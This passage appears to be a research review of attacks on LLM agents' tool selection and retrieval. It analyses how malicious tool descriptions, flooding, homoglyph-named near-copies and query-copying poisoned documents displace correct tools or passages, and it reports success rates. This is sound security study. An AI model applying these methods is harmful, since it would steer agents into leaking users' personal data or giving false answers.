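Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, had a language model write batches of tool descriptions, measured how often an agent chose each one, and used the best as parents for the next batch. They scored each new description by its selection rate plus a bonus for improving on its parent. The resulting tool took personal details as arguments and otherwise let the agent finish its task. When the attacker knew the agent's field and existing tools, four models called the malicious tool 81% to 95% of the time. Without that knowledge, the rate was 83% for Gemma-3 27B but 39% for Qwen-2.5 32B and 23% for GPT-4o-mini. The NeurIPS abstract also reports that the attack still works when an auditor screens for malicious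 tools.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but simpler attack. Agents chose among five real tools that could all do the job, so they should have picked each about 20% of the time. An attacking model then revised one tool's name and description over ten rounds, seeing after each round how often the agent had picked it. The tool's share rose to 81.6% with DeepSeek's model and 73.6% with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, but only to 34% with Llama 3.1. Adding a fixed sales pitch to the description worked better than ToolTweak on five of the six models. When the agent first paraphrased all descriptions in neutral language, ToolTweak's share with DeepSeek's model fell to 48.6%.

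The wide spread between models shows that these attacks depend on which descriptions the agent tends to choose. Jawad and Brunel point out that the attacks also assume a small list that already includes the malicious tool. Paraphrasing should be less effective against ToolFlood than against these attacks, since a neutral paraphrase keeps the meaning that the retriever scores.

A flood across several tasks needs separate tools for each, because a single text can match many requests of one kind but can't be close to every request. In *SEEM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) edited words and then characters in a tool's text to raise its rank, using only the selection system's output. On related requests in ToolBench, the edits raised the tool's presence in the top five of an OpenAI embedding retriever from 82% to 96%, and its share of first places from 13% to 59%. On arbitrary requests, the top-five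 rate rose only from 0.02% to 0.8%.

### Changing the retriever, the threshold, k and the wording

In the main results, the attacker used the same embedding model as the target. Jawad and Brunel also tested mismatched pairs of attacker and target models on ToolBench, adding text-embedding-3-large and MiniLM, a small open model.

| Target retriever | Domination, substitute is text-embedding-3-small | Domination, substitute is MiniLM |
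|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| MiniLM | 78.0% | 82.0% |

Guessing the wrong model lowers the selection rate by four to seven points when the target is MiniLM or text-embedding-3-small, and the rate stays above 91% in every pairing. But all three are general-purpose embedding models, and keyword search may behave differently. When Chen and colleagues tuned a tool's text on BM25 and moved it to the OpenAI embedding retriever, its top-five rate fell from 82% to 49%, below its starting rate. Text tuned on the embedding retriever transferred to BM25, where the rate rose from 57% to 92%.

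The threshold δ determines how many tools the attacker needs. With a small δ, the attacker's tools must be close to each query they cover, so they reliably outrank the legitimate ones, but each tool covers fewer queries.

| δ | Tools needed | Domination rate | Domination among covered queries | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 282 | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 203 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
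| 0.30 | 149 | 86% | 94% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 71 | 64% | 72% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 37 | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| 0.60 | 16 | 14% | 15% | 34% |

At a distance threshold of 0.25 or below, every query that the attacker covered five times was fully dominated. At 0.60, only 15% were, because the nearest honest tool is usually within that distance too. Dividing the overall domination rate by the rate among covered queries suggests that coverage stayed around 90% throughout. The greedy algorithm kept meeting its coverage target, but at higher thresholds covering a query was less likely to result in domination.

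The main experiments used δ = 0.3, which Jawad and Brunel describe as the 5% quantile of distances between queries and honest tools. This makes sense only if they mean the distance from each query to its nearest honest tool. If they meant all pairs, nearly 600 ToolBench tools would be within 0.3 of a typical query, but the nearest one is on average more than 0.4 away. If the quantile is for nearest-tool distances, α is 5%, and independence would predict that the attacker dominates at least 95% of covered queries. The measured 94% is close to that, but the measurement is too coarse to settle whether independence holds. Every domination and selection rate in this test is an even percentage, as would happen if the test used the 50 test requests of a single task. If so, the standard error at 86% is about five points, which would also explain the gap between this 86% and the 91% in the main results.

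The attacker must also guess k. A quota of 5 is more than enough if the system returns three tools, but if it returns ten, the five covering tools fill only half the list, and the honest tool that ranked first moves to sixth place and stays visible. In practice the attack may be weakened less than this, because tools chosen for neighbouring queries are often close enough to take some of the remaining places. An attacker unsure of k can raise the quota, but a quota of 10 requires the set to cover each query with twice as many tools.

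Rephrasing requests has little effect. With the same 100 tools, Jawad and Brunel rewrote the test requests in six ways. Paraphrasing and a more formal tone left the domination rate at about 89%. Padding requests to more than 50 words lowered it to 81.2%, and cutting them to eight words lowered it to 78.0%. GPT-4o's selection rate stayed within two points of its original 84.6% in every case. The rewritten requests still belonged to the ten tasks, so the test shows that the flood covers different wordings of the same kind of request.

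### Smaller budgets and sparse catalogues

The evidence is much less clear for small floods. Jawad and Brunel list results for each ToolBench task with a budget of 30 tools, and the average distance from a test request to the nearest honest tool.

| Task | Distance to nearest honest tool | Domination rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email validation | 0.36 | 30% | 64% |
| Financial insights | 0.42 | 16% | 82% |
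| Text messaging | 0.45 | 50% | 100% |
| Movie discovery | 0.47 | 44% | 78% |
| Air quality | 0.48 | 72% | 81% |
| Fitness plans | 0.48 | 38% | 78% |
| Route planning | 0.48 | 26% | 62% |
| Medical services | 0.51 | 48% | 94% |
| Music | 0.53 | 48% | 68% |
| Food and recipes | 0.54 | 36% | 84% |

The domination rates average 41% for a budget of 30 tools, but the same paper elsewhere reports 84–88% for that budget. The difference is far too large to be sampling error. The threshold test fits the lower figure better, since 37 tools dominated 30% of lists there and 24 tools dominated 20%. However, that test reached those budgets by loosening δ instead of stopping early. Until someone reconciles the two figures, the results for 100 tools or more are safer to rely on, and it is unsafe to conclude that 30 tools are enough to capture a task.

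At this budget, the selection rate falls less than the domination rate, averaging 79%. In the financial task, the attacker dominated only 16% of lists but won 82% of selections, so when an honest tool was still on the list, an attacker's tool was selected at least 79% of the time.

Jawad and Brunel suggest that the attack works best where the catalogue is sparse, because the attacker's tools can more easily outrank every honest tool when none lies near the request. This follows from the condition for domination, but the data support it only weakly. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between distance and domination rate is 0.37, and with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. Air quality, fitness and route planning all have an average distance of 0.48, but their domination rates are 72%, 38% and 26%. The correlation between distance and selection is weaker,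 at 0.21.

PoisonedRAG, with 100 tools in each catalogue, dominated 95% of lists in MetaTool and 82% in ToolBench, which has about 59 times as many legitimate tools. This also suggests that sparse catalogues are easier to flood, although the requests differed too. The implication for catalogue operators would be that the most exposed tasks are those with only a distant match, including tasks whose one correct tool has a vague description.

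### When the agent declines to call a tool

An agent shown only attacker tools could refuse to call any of them, but this seldom happened in Jawad and Brunel's test with 100 tools. GPT-4o refused 7.0% of the time under attack, up from 2.0% without it, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3.8% of the time, up from 0.2%.

Newer models might be more careful. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a situation that resembles full domination. They turned the solution steps of mathematics problems into more than 12,000 small tools, then gave models each problem with the right tools replaced by five others from the same branch of mathematics. GPT-4o-mini still called a tool for 67.2% of problems. Claude 4.6 did so for 15.2%, down from 65.6% when it had the right tools, and GPT-5 for 0.3%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro called tools more often without the right ones, for 17.6% of problems compared with 5.4%.

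These figures probably make the newer models look better than they are. GPT-5 could solve 99% of the problems by itself and rarely used even the right tools. An agent that has to send a text message or look up today's air quality can't do so without a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a test in which the model needs a tool it doesn't have. For example, it gets a calculator and a question about the weather. The test counts how often the model misuses the irrelevant tool or makes up a better one. The paper concludes that enhancing a model's reasoning makes such errors more common.

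Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured caution across a wider range of situations. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. In one of its eight categories, the available tools are insufficient for the task. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back when they should.

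Flooding is likely to be a harder case than any of these, because ToolFlood's descriptions are written to fit the query, whereas a careful reader can tell from the descriptions in the three benchmarks that the tools don't fit. The flooded list for scheduling language study included tools named review_schedule_creator and daily_learning_scheduler, and nothing in those names gives an agent a reason to abstain. It would have to distrust tools that seem exactly right, perhaps because it recognises none of their publishers.

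### Limits of the experiments

The attacker in these tests knew the ten tasks in advance and had 100 sample requests for each, of the same kind as the test requests. Real users are less predictable. Jawad and Brunel didn't test whether the attacker's tools also displace legitimate ones for other tasks, and the SEEM results on arbitrary requests suggest that they mostly would not.

Two of the three selectors, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, and the third, GPT-5-mini, dates from 2025. Newer selectors would not change the domination rates, but they could change the abstention rates and the selection rates for partly flooded lists.

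The tested agent also searches only once, using the user's words. An agent such as Claude writes its own search queries and can search again or ask for a longer list if the results look poor. The attacker would then have to cover the agent's phrasing as well as the user's, and fill a list whose length may change between searches.

None of these studies tested flooding on a live catalogue. A live marketplace may rank tools partly by usage or ratings, which would put 145 new tools with no users at a disadvantage. Its staff might also notice a sudden batch of similar submissions for one task. But a real attacker could publish the tools slowly and watch which ones get called, information that ToolFlood did not have.

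## Flooding with near-copies of the correct tool

An attacker who can see which tool an agent picks doesn't have to guess which description will do well. The attacker can copy that tool, publish several variants, watch the next choice and revise. Yeon and colleagues call this top-N saturation. They study it with ToolCert, which measures how often an agent still ends up with a suitable tool while someone keeps adding misleading ones. The 2026 revision of their paper is titled *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* and renames the method LLMCert-T.

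A near-copy of the correct tool has almost the same embedding, so the two score almost the same for any request. The copy ranks next to the correct tool, but it may rank just below it, where it doesn't help push the correct tool out of the top k results. ToolFlood avoids this weakness by selecting tools that are close to the requests themselves.

### How one trial works

The main experiments use 300 tools from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. MiniLM, the small embedding model, picks a top-10 list, and Llama-3.1 8B chooses one tool from it. Each trial takes a single request and runs as follows:

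1. The attacker sends the request to the agent, as any customer could, and notes which tool it picks. This is the benchmark's correct tool in 76% of cases. Otherwise the attacker copies a different one.
2. A language model, Gemma-3 4B, writes five near-copies. Simple rules then copy the argument list of a tool the agent has used, replace letters in names with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and add labels such as "v2" or "official".
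3. The retriever ranks all 305 tools, and the agent chooses from the top ten.
4. If the choice is suitable, the attacker learns what it was and writes five replacements, asking the model to make them more persuasive than that choice. The trial continues for up to ten rounds.

The injected tools are metadata with no working program behind them, so choosing one counts as a failure. A trial succeeds only if the list contains a suitable tool and the agent picks a suitable one in all ten rounds.

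### From trials to a bound

Each trial therefore gives one success or failure, however many rounds it lasts. Yeon and colleagues run 1,000 independent trials and calculate a 95% confidence limit on the true success rate with the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation.

The ten-round saturation test serves as an example. The success rates in its five batches of 200 trials average 18%, or 180 successes in 1,000. The upper bound is the value of p at which 180 or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

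Σ C(1000, j) p^j (1 − p)^(1000 − j) = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to 180.

The solution is p ≈ 0.20, the figure in the paper. If the true rate were higher, so few successes would be surprising. The corresponding lower bound is about 0.16, the value of p at which 180 or more successes would be equally surprising.

Both bounds describe the agent's success rate against this particular attacker, Gemma-3 4B with these instructions and editing rules, using this catalogue and retriever. The strongest possible attacker would do at least as much damage, so the agent's success rate against it can't exceed 0.20 either. The lower bound doesn't carry over, because a stronger attacker could push the rate below it. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the work, claimed too much by presenting a lower bound as the agent's worst-case performance.

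A language model also judges whether each chosen tool is suitable. It agreed with human reviewers on 93% of 200 sampled outcomes, and correcting for the outcomes it wrongly counted as successes would lower the saturation bound from 0.20 to 0.15.

### Results over ten rounds

Without injected tools, the upper bound is 0.81. Under saturation it falls to 0.55 after one round, 0.33 after five and 0.20 after ten.

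Most failures happen early. A bound of 0.55 corresponds to about 52% of trials surviving the first round. If trials had kept failing at that rate, fewer than one in 500 would have survived all ten rounds, but 18% did. Requests evidently differ in how many copies it takes to make them fail.

Feedback from the agent adds little to the saturation attack. When the attacker revised the tools for just as many rounds without seeing the agent's choices, the bound still fell to 0.24. When the attacker instead wrote all the candidates at once and kept those the retriever scored highest, it fell to 0.27. Feedback made a much bigger difference to a related attack, distractor selection, which uses tools that look more authoritative than the working ones but don't do the job. There the bound was 0.20 with feedback and 0.37 without. This makes sense because the attacker learns from feedback what the agent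 finds attractive, which helps with persuasion more than with ranking. Saturation depended more on the mechanical edits to names, arguments and labels than on feedback. Without those edits, the bound rose to 0.37.

The rule that one failure ends a trial suits irreversible actions, such as leaking a password. It is too strict for harmless mistakes, because an agent that gets a useless result can try again. In one-round trials, one retry raised the saturation bound from 0.55 to 0.61, or to 0.67 if the system first removed the failed tool. Two retries, with the error from the failed call added to the agent's context, raised it to 0.73.

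The previous version of the ToolCert paper reported lower bounds of 0.92 without an attack, 0.43 after one round and 0.09 after ten. The experiments must have changed between versions, because the switch from lower to upper bounds can't explain the different figures. With 1,000 trials, the two bounds are never much more than five percentage points apart, and no success rate can be both above 0.92 and below 0.81. Numbers from the two versions therefore shouldn't be mixed.

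### Can five tools hide the correct one?

Yeon and colleagues report that saturation displaced the correct tool from the list in 21% of trials at one round and 89% at ten (91% in the paper's previous version). Both ten-round figures are hard to reconcile with the counting rule, under which five injected tools can push a tool out of a list of ten only if its clean rank is 6 or lower. Extra rounds shouldn't change that, because the request and the honest tools stay the same throughout a trial, and each round's five tools replace the previous five. Yeon and colleagues also say they keep the budget below the list length so that injected tools alone can't fill the list.

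Part of the figure is explained by suitable tools ranking poorly even without an attack. The requests are harder to match than usual because a language model has placed each one inside a short story about the person asking. Without an attack, the agent succeeds on 77% of requests, but on 95% if the researchers guarantee that a suitable tool is on the list. The retriever must therefore already miss every suitable tool for roughly 18% of requests. If the 21% includes those cases, the flood removed the tool in only about 3% of first-round trials.

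The 89% needs another explanation. An agent that succeeds on 77% of clean requests must have a suitable tool in its top ten at least that often. For five copies to push the tool out of the top ten in 89% of trials, the tool would have to rank sixth to tenth for about two-thirds of all requests and in the top five for no more than 11%. A retriever that finds the right tool so often is unlikely to rank it that low.

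In the first round, about 48% of trials failed, but the correct tool was missing from the list in only 21%. So in at least 27% of trials, the agent chose another tool even though the correct one was on the list.

The remaining explanation is a larger budget than the method describes, and one of the paper's examples suggests it. For a request about the weather in Berlin, the attacker inserts five near-copies, and by round five, duplicates occupy all ten places. Five tools can't fill ten places, but if tools from earlier rounds stayed in the catalogue, the attacker would have ten after two rounds and 50 after ten, enough to exclude a tool of any rank. The paper doesn't reconcile this example with its statement that each round's tools replace those from the round before.

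The 89% probably counts trials in which the list lost the one tool that the benchmark labels as correct, even if another suitable tool remained. It also can't mean that the list contained no suitable tool, because then at most 11% of trials could have succeeded, and 18% did. Either way, it isn't evidence that five injected tools can push a well-ranked tool out of a list of ten.

Two more tests varied the number of injected tools and the length of the list. The second test used a different catalogue, built from OpenAPI descriptions of web services. The fourth column shows the result of the counting rule, assuming old tools are actually removed from the catalogue.

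| Catalogue | List length | Tools injected per round | Clean ranks they could exclude | Upper bound after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 10 | 1 | 10 only | 0.47 |
| BFCL | 10 | 5 | 6 to 10 | 0.20 |
| BFCL | 10 | 10 | any | 0.08 |
| OpenAPI | 5 | 5 | any | 0.08 |
| OpenAPI | 10 | 5 | 6 to 10 | 0.22 |
| OpenAPI | 15 | 5 | 11 to 15 | 0.28 |

As the rule predicts, the bound is lowest, at 0.08, in the two settings where the attacker has enough tools to push any correct tool out of the list. But adding one tool per round, which can push out only the last item, lowers the bound from 0.81 to 0.47. Unless the added tools accumulated across rounds, nearly all of that drop must come from wrong choices among the listed tools. The same reasoning applies to the list of 15, where five added tools could push out very few correct ones, yet the bound is only 0.28.

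Catalogue size hardly matters, as going from 100 to 500 OpenAPI tools only lowered the bound from 0.24 to 0.21. Jawad and Brunel's suggestion that sparse catalogues are easier to flood may not apply to near-copies, which stay close to the correct tool however many unrelated tools the catalogue contains.

### When the correct tool stays on the list

Yeon and colleagues directly tested how much improving retrieval could help. Whenever the top ten contained no suitable tool, they replaced the lowest-ranked item with the correct one and left the injected tools in place. They ran this test on distractor selection, not saturation. Over ten rounds, the upper bound rose from 0.20 to 0.43. The rise was similar in the previous version, from 0.28 to 0.44.

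With the correct tool guaranteed, the agent chose well for 95% of requests when nobody was attacking. The retriever can't have caused the drop to 0.43 or less under attack. Some of the drop comes from requiring ten good choices in a row instead of one, and the rest comes from persuasive labels misleading an agent that could see the right answer. The guarantee also improved the result without an attack by 18 points, so part of the rise from 0.20 to 0.43 probably comes from fixing ordinary retrieval misses. A perfect retriever would help, but most ten-round trials would still fail.

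The agents in these tests ran on small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested larger and newer models in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. They skipped retrieval and showed each model two tools from different servers, a real one that fetches and stores a dataset and an attacker's version of it. They varied how much of the real tool's metadata the attacker copied and ran 50 trials per combination, using ten wordings of the request.

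An attacker's tool that copied the real tool's name and description but took unrelated arguments fooled none of the five models. When the copy also accepted the right arguments, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked the user for clarification in the other 94%, so it never simply picked the real tool.

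A model with no basis for telling two tools apart should pick each about half the time. A rate of 100% suggests that some small detail, such as list order or a difference in the arguments, determined the choice, and the rate may not hold in other systems. The more general finding is that none of the models could reliably identify the real tool from its metadata. Claude's caution prevents most wrong calls, but the user must still decide which provider is genuine, and that disruption may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service.

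The tool's name also affects which tool models choose. When the attacker's tool had the same description and arguments as the real one but an unrelated name, four of the five models always chose the real tool, and DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's in 22% of trials. But a distinctive name offers little protection in practice, because the attacker can copy it too. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a server, so two servers can offer tools with the same name. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that clients should tie each tool to a verified provider.

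### Near-copies in real catalogues

A batch of near-copies can be hard to notice because honest developers often copy one another. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,470 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. They detected at least one close relative for 66.8% of the skills, and 95% of the matching pairs had different authors. They estimated that the collection contained about 56,000 distinct skills.

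Developers also copy MCP servers. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, collected the code of 7,508 servers and checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among the pairs that shared the most code, 60% were true clones. The study compared the tools' code, so it doesn't show how often their descriptions match. It also found that the median description in the MCP marketplaces is ten tokens long, so a copier has little text to imitate.

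These habits make it harder to use duplicate filters against saturation. A filter that removes only exact copies will miss most variants. In the skills collection, exact matching found 20,016 redundant entries, while Zhu and colleagues' detector found 81,427. A filter loose enough to catch the rest would also remove many honest adaptations, and it couldn't use similarity alone to pick out the genuine tool to keep from a group of near-copies.

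## Flooding a document collection when the queries are known

An attacker who knows what users will ask of a document collection can copy the question into a document, rather than imitate the item they want to hide, as with a near-copy of a tool. Blocker documents and PoisonedRAG's passages both use this method. The attacker can publish five such documents as easily as one.

Sung and colleagues measured how these documents change the list the model receives. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) measured what five language models answer when several false passages agree.

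### Documents that repeat the question

Sung and colleagues ran 300 queries on SciFact and 323 on NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 medical documents, retrieving the top ten documents for each. For each query, they added one, three or five documents containing the full query followed by an instruction from a public set of prompt injections. They tested BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA, an older embedding method based on which words tend to occur together), the hybrid retriever that merges the two, and BGE-small, a pretrained neural embedding model.

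They scored ranking quality with a standard measure, nDCG@10, which gives more credit to correct documents nearer the top. For a query with one correct document in place i, the score is

nDCG = 1 / log₂(i + 1),

so first place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. A document below tenth place earns nothing. With several correct documents, the measure adds up their credits and divides by the highest total possible.

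The table shows the results for five added documents per query. Under "one query", the only documents added to the collection were the five written for the query being tested, about 0.1% of the total. Under "all queries", five documents were added for every query.

| Collection | Retriever | Ranking quality: clean | One query | All queries | Evidence retention: clean | One query | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
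| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 80.0% | 74.0% | 55.0% |
| SciFact | LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 0.085 | 45.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| SciFact | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.138 | 66.3% | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | – | – | – | – |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 67.8% | 61.9% | 54.8% |
| NFCorpus | LSA | 0.221 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 56.3% | 49.8% | 32.8% |
| NFCorpus | Hybrid | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 62.2% | 55.1% | 52.0% |
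| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | – | – | – | – |

On SciFact, at least one added document reached the top ten for every query with every retriever. On NFCorpus, when one query was attacked, exposure ranged from 82% with LSA to 99% with BGE-small.

The question in the malicious documents accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect, so an attacker who only wants to exclude correct documents can leave out the malicious instruction. On SciFact, adding the instruction made no difference to BM25's ranking quality and almost none to that of the other retrievers. On NFCorpus, it weakened the attack. BGE-small's ranking quality was 0.137 when the documents contained only the question and 0.205 when they also contained the instruction. NFCorpus queries are very short, with 2.5 usable words on average, so even a brief instruction makes up much of the document and pulls its embedding away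 from the query.

### Why ranking quality falls further than evidence retention

The hybrid retriever's ranking quality on SciFact fell by 61%, from 0.465 to 0.183, but its evidence retention fell by only 17%, from 66.3% to 54.7%. The counting rule explains both figures. Five documents that outrank the correct one move it down five places, which has the following effect on a list of ten:

| Clean rank | Score before | Rank after | Score after |
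|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 11 | 0 |

A correct document that ranked first loses nearly two-thirds of its score but stays on the list. Only documents that ranked sixth to tenth drop off.

If all five documents outrank the correct one, each query that keeps its correct document must score between 0.289 and 0.356. Since 54.7% of queries keep it, overall ranking quality must be between 0.158 and 0.195. Sung and colleagues measured 0.183, which is consistent with this ordering. The calculation assumes one correct document per query, which is roughly true of SciFact.

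The results for smaller budgets reveal where the hybrid retriever had placed the correct documents before the attack:

| Documents added | Ranking quality | Evidence retention | Clean ranks that drop off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.465 | 66.3% | none |
| 1 | 0.328 | 64.7% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.232 | 59.3% | 8 to 10 |
| 5 | 0.183 | 54.7% | 6 to 10 |

By this reading, 199 of the 300 queries had a correct document in the clean top ten, including 164 that had one in the top five. For the other 35, the attack pushed the correct document out of the results. These counts are approximate because a hybrid retriever scores documents by their ranks in the two lists it merges, and added documents can slightly change the order of the original ones.

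Of the added documents, the first caused the largest drop in ranking quality and the smallest drop in evidence retention. *VerTox* (2026) shows a similar pattern in ranking quality for several neural retrievers and rerankers across eight datasets. Its attack generates one document for each top result, and ranking quality fell most sharply with the first one or two.

nDCG suits lists read by people, who start at the top and often stop early. A language model receives all ten documents. Their order can influence it, but a correct document in sixth place is still available to it. Evidence retention is therefore a better measure of whether flooding has excluded the correct documents.

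Evidence retention was not measured for BGE-small, but the same reasoning gives an estimate. If all five added documents outranked the correct one on SciFact, a ranking quality of 0.271 implies that between 76% and 94% of queries kept a correct document, more than with the hybrid retriever. A better retriever places more correct documents in the top five, where this attack can't exclude them, but it doesn't keep the attacker's documents out.

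The attack looks mild on this measure because it could fill only five of the list's ten places. The same documents would have filled a list of five for nearly every SciFact query, and writing ten instead of five takes almost no extra effort.

### Knowing only part of the question

Real attackers seldom know the exact wording of a query. Sung and colleagues therefore gave the attacker only two or four randomly chosen words from each query, excluding common words such as "the". They again added five documents per query and used the hybrid retriever.

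| Queries | Usable words per query | Two words: share known | Exposure | Four words: share known | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 28% | 51% | 55% | 94% |
| SciFact, 162 longest | 10.6 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 81% | 85% | 97% | 90% |

The 162 longer SciFact queries are the best test. An attacker who knew a fifth of a query's words got at least one document into the top-k list for 40% of these queries, and one who knew two-fifths did so for 90%. The NFCorpus figures overstate the threat, because knowing two words meant knowing the whole query for 58% of its queries.

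These are exposure rates, so a document in tenth place counts as much as one in first. A document that shares four of ten words with the query will usually score lower than one that shares all ten, and will outrank fewer correct documents. An attacker probably needs much less knowledge of the query to inject a single item than to exclude the correct ones, but no one has measured evidence retention when the attacker has only partial knowledge.

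### When many questions are attacked at once

Attacking every SciFact query took 1,500 documents, 22% of the enlarged collection. Evidence retention fell much further, from 74% to 55% with BM25 and from 54.7% to 41% with the hybrid retriever. Each query still had only five documents written for it, but documents written for other queries were also reaching its results.

With BM25, the average number of attacker documents in the top ten rose from 5.0 to 6.2. The 19-point fall in retention suggests that the extra documents were concentrated on a minority of queries. One extra document per query would have caused only a small loss, because it would have displaced only correct documents that had ranked fifth. If about a quarter of queries received a second full set of five and the rest received none, the average would be 6.2 and retention would fall to 56%, close to the measured 55%. The same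 calculation for the hybrid retriever predicts 40%, compared with a measured 41%.

The likely cause is that SciFact's queries are scientific claims, some of which differ by only a word or two. A search for one such claim also retrieves the documents planted for the other, so five documents per claim can fill a list of ten. An attacker who targets a cluster of similar questions can therefore reach full domination with half as many documents per question. ToolFlood needs fewer tools than requests for the same reason.

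LSA, which represents texts more coarsely, suffered more spillover. On NFCorpus, attacker documents took 7.2 of the ten places on average, and evidence retention fell from 50% to 33%. Documents aimed at the query appeared for 80.5% of queries, while attacker documents of any kind appeared for 96.6%, so an operator who counted only the targeted documents would have missed some of the spillover.

An attacker would need far more than 1,500 documents to reach the same proportion in a collection of millions, but the proportion doesn't matter under the counting rule. Covering most of the likely questions is most plausible for a small, specialised collection, such as a company's help pages.

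### What the model answers

Sung and colleagues examined only the list of retrieved results. Lee and Kim's benchmark covers the step after retrieval, with 2,982 questions from NQ and HotpotQA and six false passages for each question. All six support the same wrong answer but appear to come from separate sources. This is the document version of a Sybil attack, in which one party operates many identities that appear independent.

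The passages are ordinary prose of about 100 words each. Llama-3.1-8B wrote them in deliberately different wording, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected any set in which three or more passages supported only the correct answer. Two passages in a set share on average 32% of their combined vocabulary. The legitimate collection consists of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

Lee and Kim tested five models as readers in three conditions. The first had no attack. In the second, they added the six passages to the candidate pool and a reranker chose the top ten. In the third, called forced exposure, they fixed the list at six false passages, two that supported the correct answer and two others from the honest collection. Each table cell gives the percentages of answers for no attack / attack / forced exposure, using an embedding retriever followed by a reranker.

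| Reader | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 / 35 / 19 | 1 / 18 / 21 | 20 / 14 / 36 | 32 / 33 / 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46 / 32 / 15 | 1 / 16 / 17 | 26 / 24 / 49 | 27 / 29 / 19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45 / 33 / 18 | 1 / 15 / 21 | 27 / 19 / 20 | 28 / 33 / 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 / 27 / 14 | 1 / 22 / 22 | 33 / 22 / 43 | 24 / 30 / 21 |
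| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 / 21 / 12 | 1 / 15 / 16 | 43 / 37 / 48 | 26 / 27 / 23 |

In the ordinary attack, the average share of correct answers fell from 42% to 30%, and the share giving the attacker's answer rose from 1% to 17%. Every model abstained less often. For some questions that the model would have left unanswered, the retrieved results now included a confident, false answer.

Exclusion can explain little of this damage, because a passage supporting the correct answer remained on the list for 90% of questions. The false passages took about four of the ten places on average, and by the counting rule, four passages can push out only documents that ranked seventh or lower. Lee and Kim made the attack easier by putting the passages straight into the candidate pool. A real attacker would first have to get them past the retriever.

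Forced exposure always shows the reader two correct passages, so they cannot be crowded out. It measures how readers respond when false passages outnumber correct ones by three to one. Raising the number of false passages from about four to six cut correct answers by nearly half, to 16%, but the share giving the attacker's answer rose only from 17% to 20%. Except with GPT-OSS-120B, most of the lost correct answers became abstentions.

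*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) rules out exclusion in another way, by lengthening the list from five places to six so that the attacker's document displaces nothing. Lee and Kim's benchmark has no condition in which the reader gets a list without correct passages, so its results can't predict what happens under full domination.

A single success rate does not show how models differ across the four outcomes. Under forced exposure, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B both gave the attacker's answer 21% of the time. But Qwen abstained on 36% of questions and gave other wrong answers on 24%, while GPT-OSS abstained on 20% and gave other wrong answers on 41%, which is worse for a user. Part of the difference is an artefact, because GPT-OSS ran out of space on 14% to 23% of its answers and the scoring counted these unfinished answers as wrong.

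Lee and Kim also tracked individual questions. Of those that Qwen2.5-72B had answered correctly without an attack, it still answered 30% correctly under forced exposure, switched to the attacker's answer for 26%, abstained on 31% and gave a different wrong answer to 12%. On average, the attacker's answer appeared in 28% of responses on TriviaQA, which asks for single facts, and 18% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining several.

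### Why varied passages work better than copies

Lee and Kim tested what the varied wording contributes by replacing the six passages with six near-identical ones. The test used 500 questions, Qwen2.5-72B and forced exposure.

| Six false passages | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

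Varied passages produced the attacker's answer almost six times as often, a difference of 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4).

One reason is probably that models give exact repetition less weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most tested models discount repeated messages much more than the effect of a single message would predict. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which duplicating a retrieved item word for word did not change overall answer accuracy.

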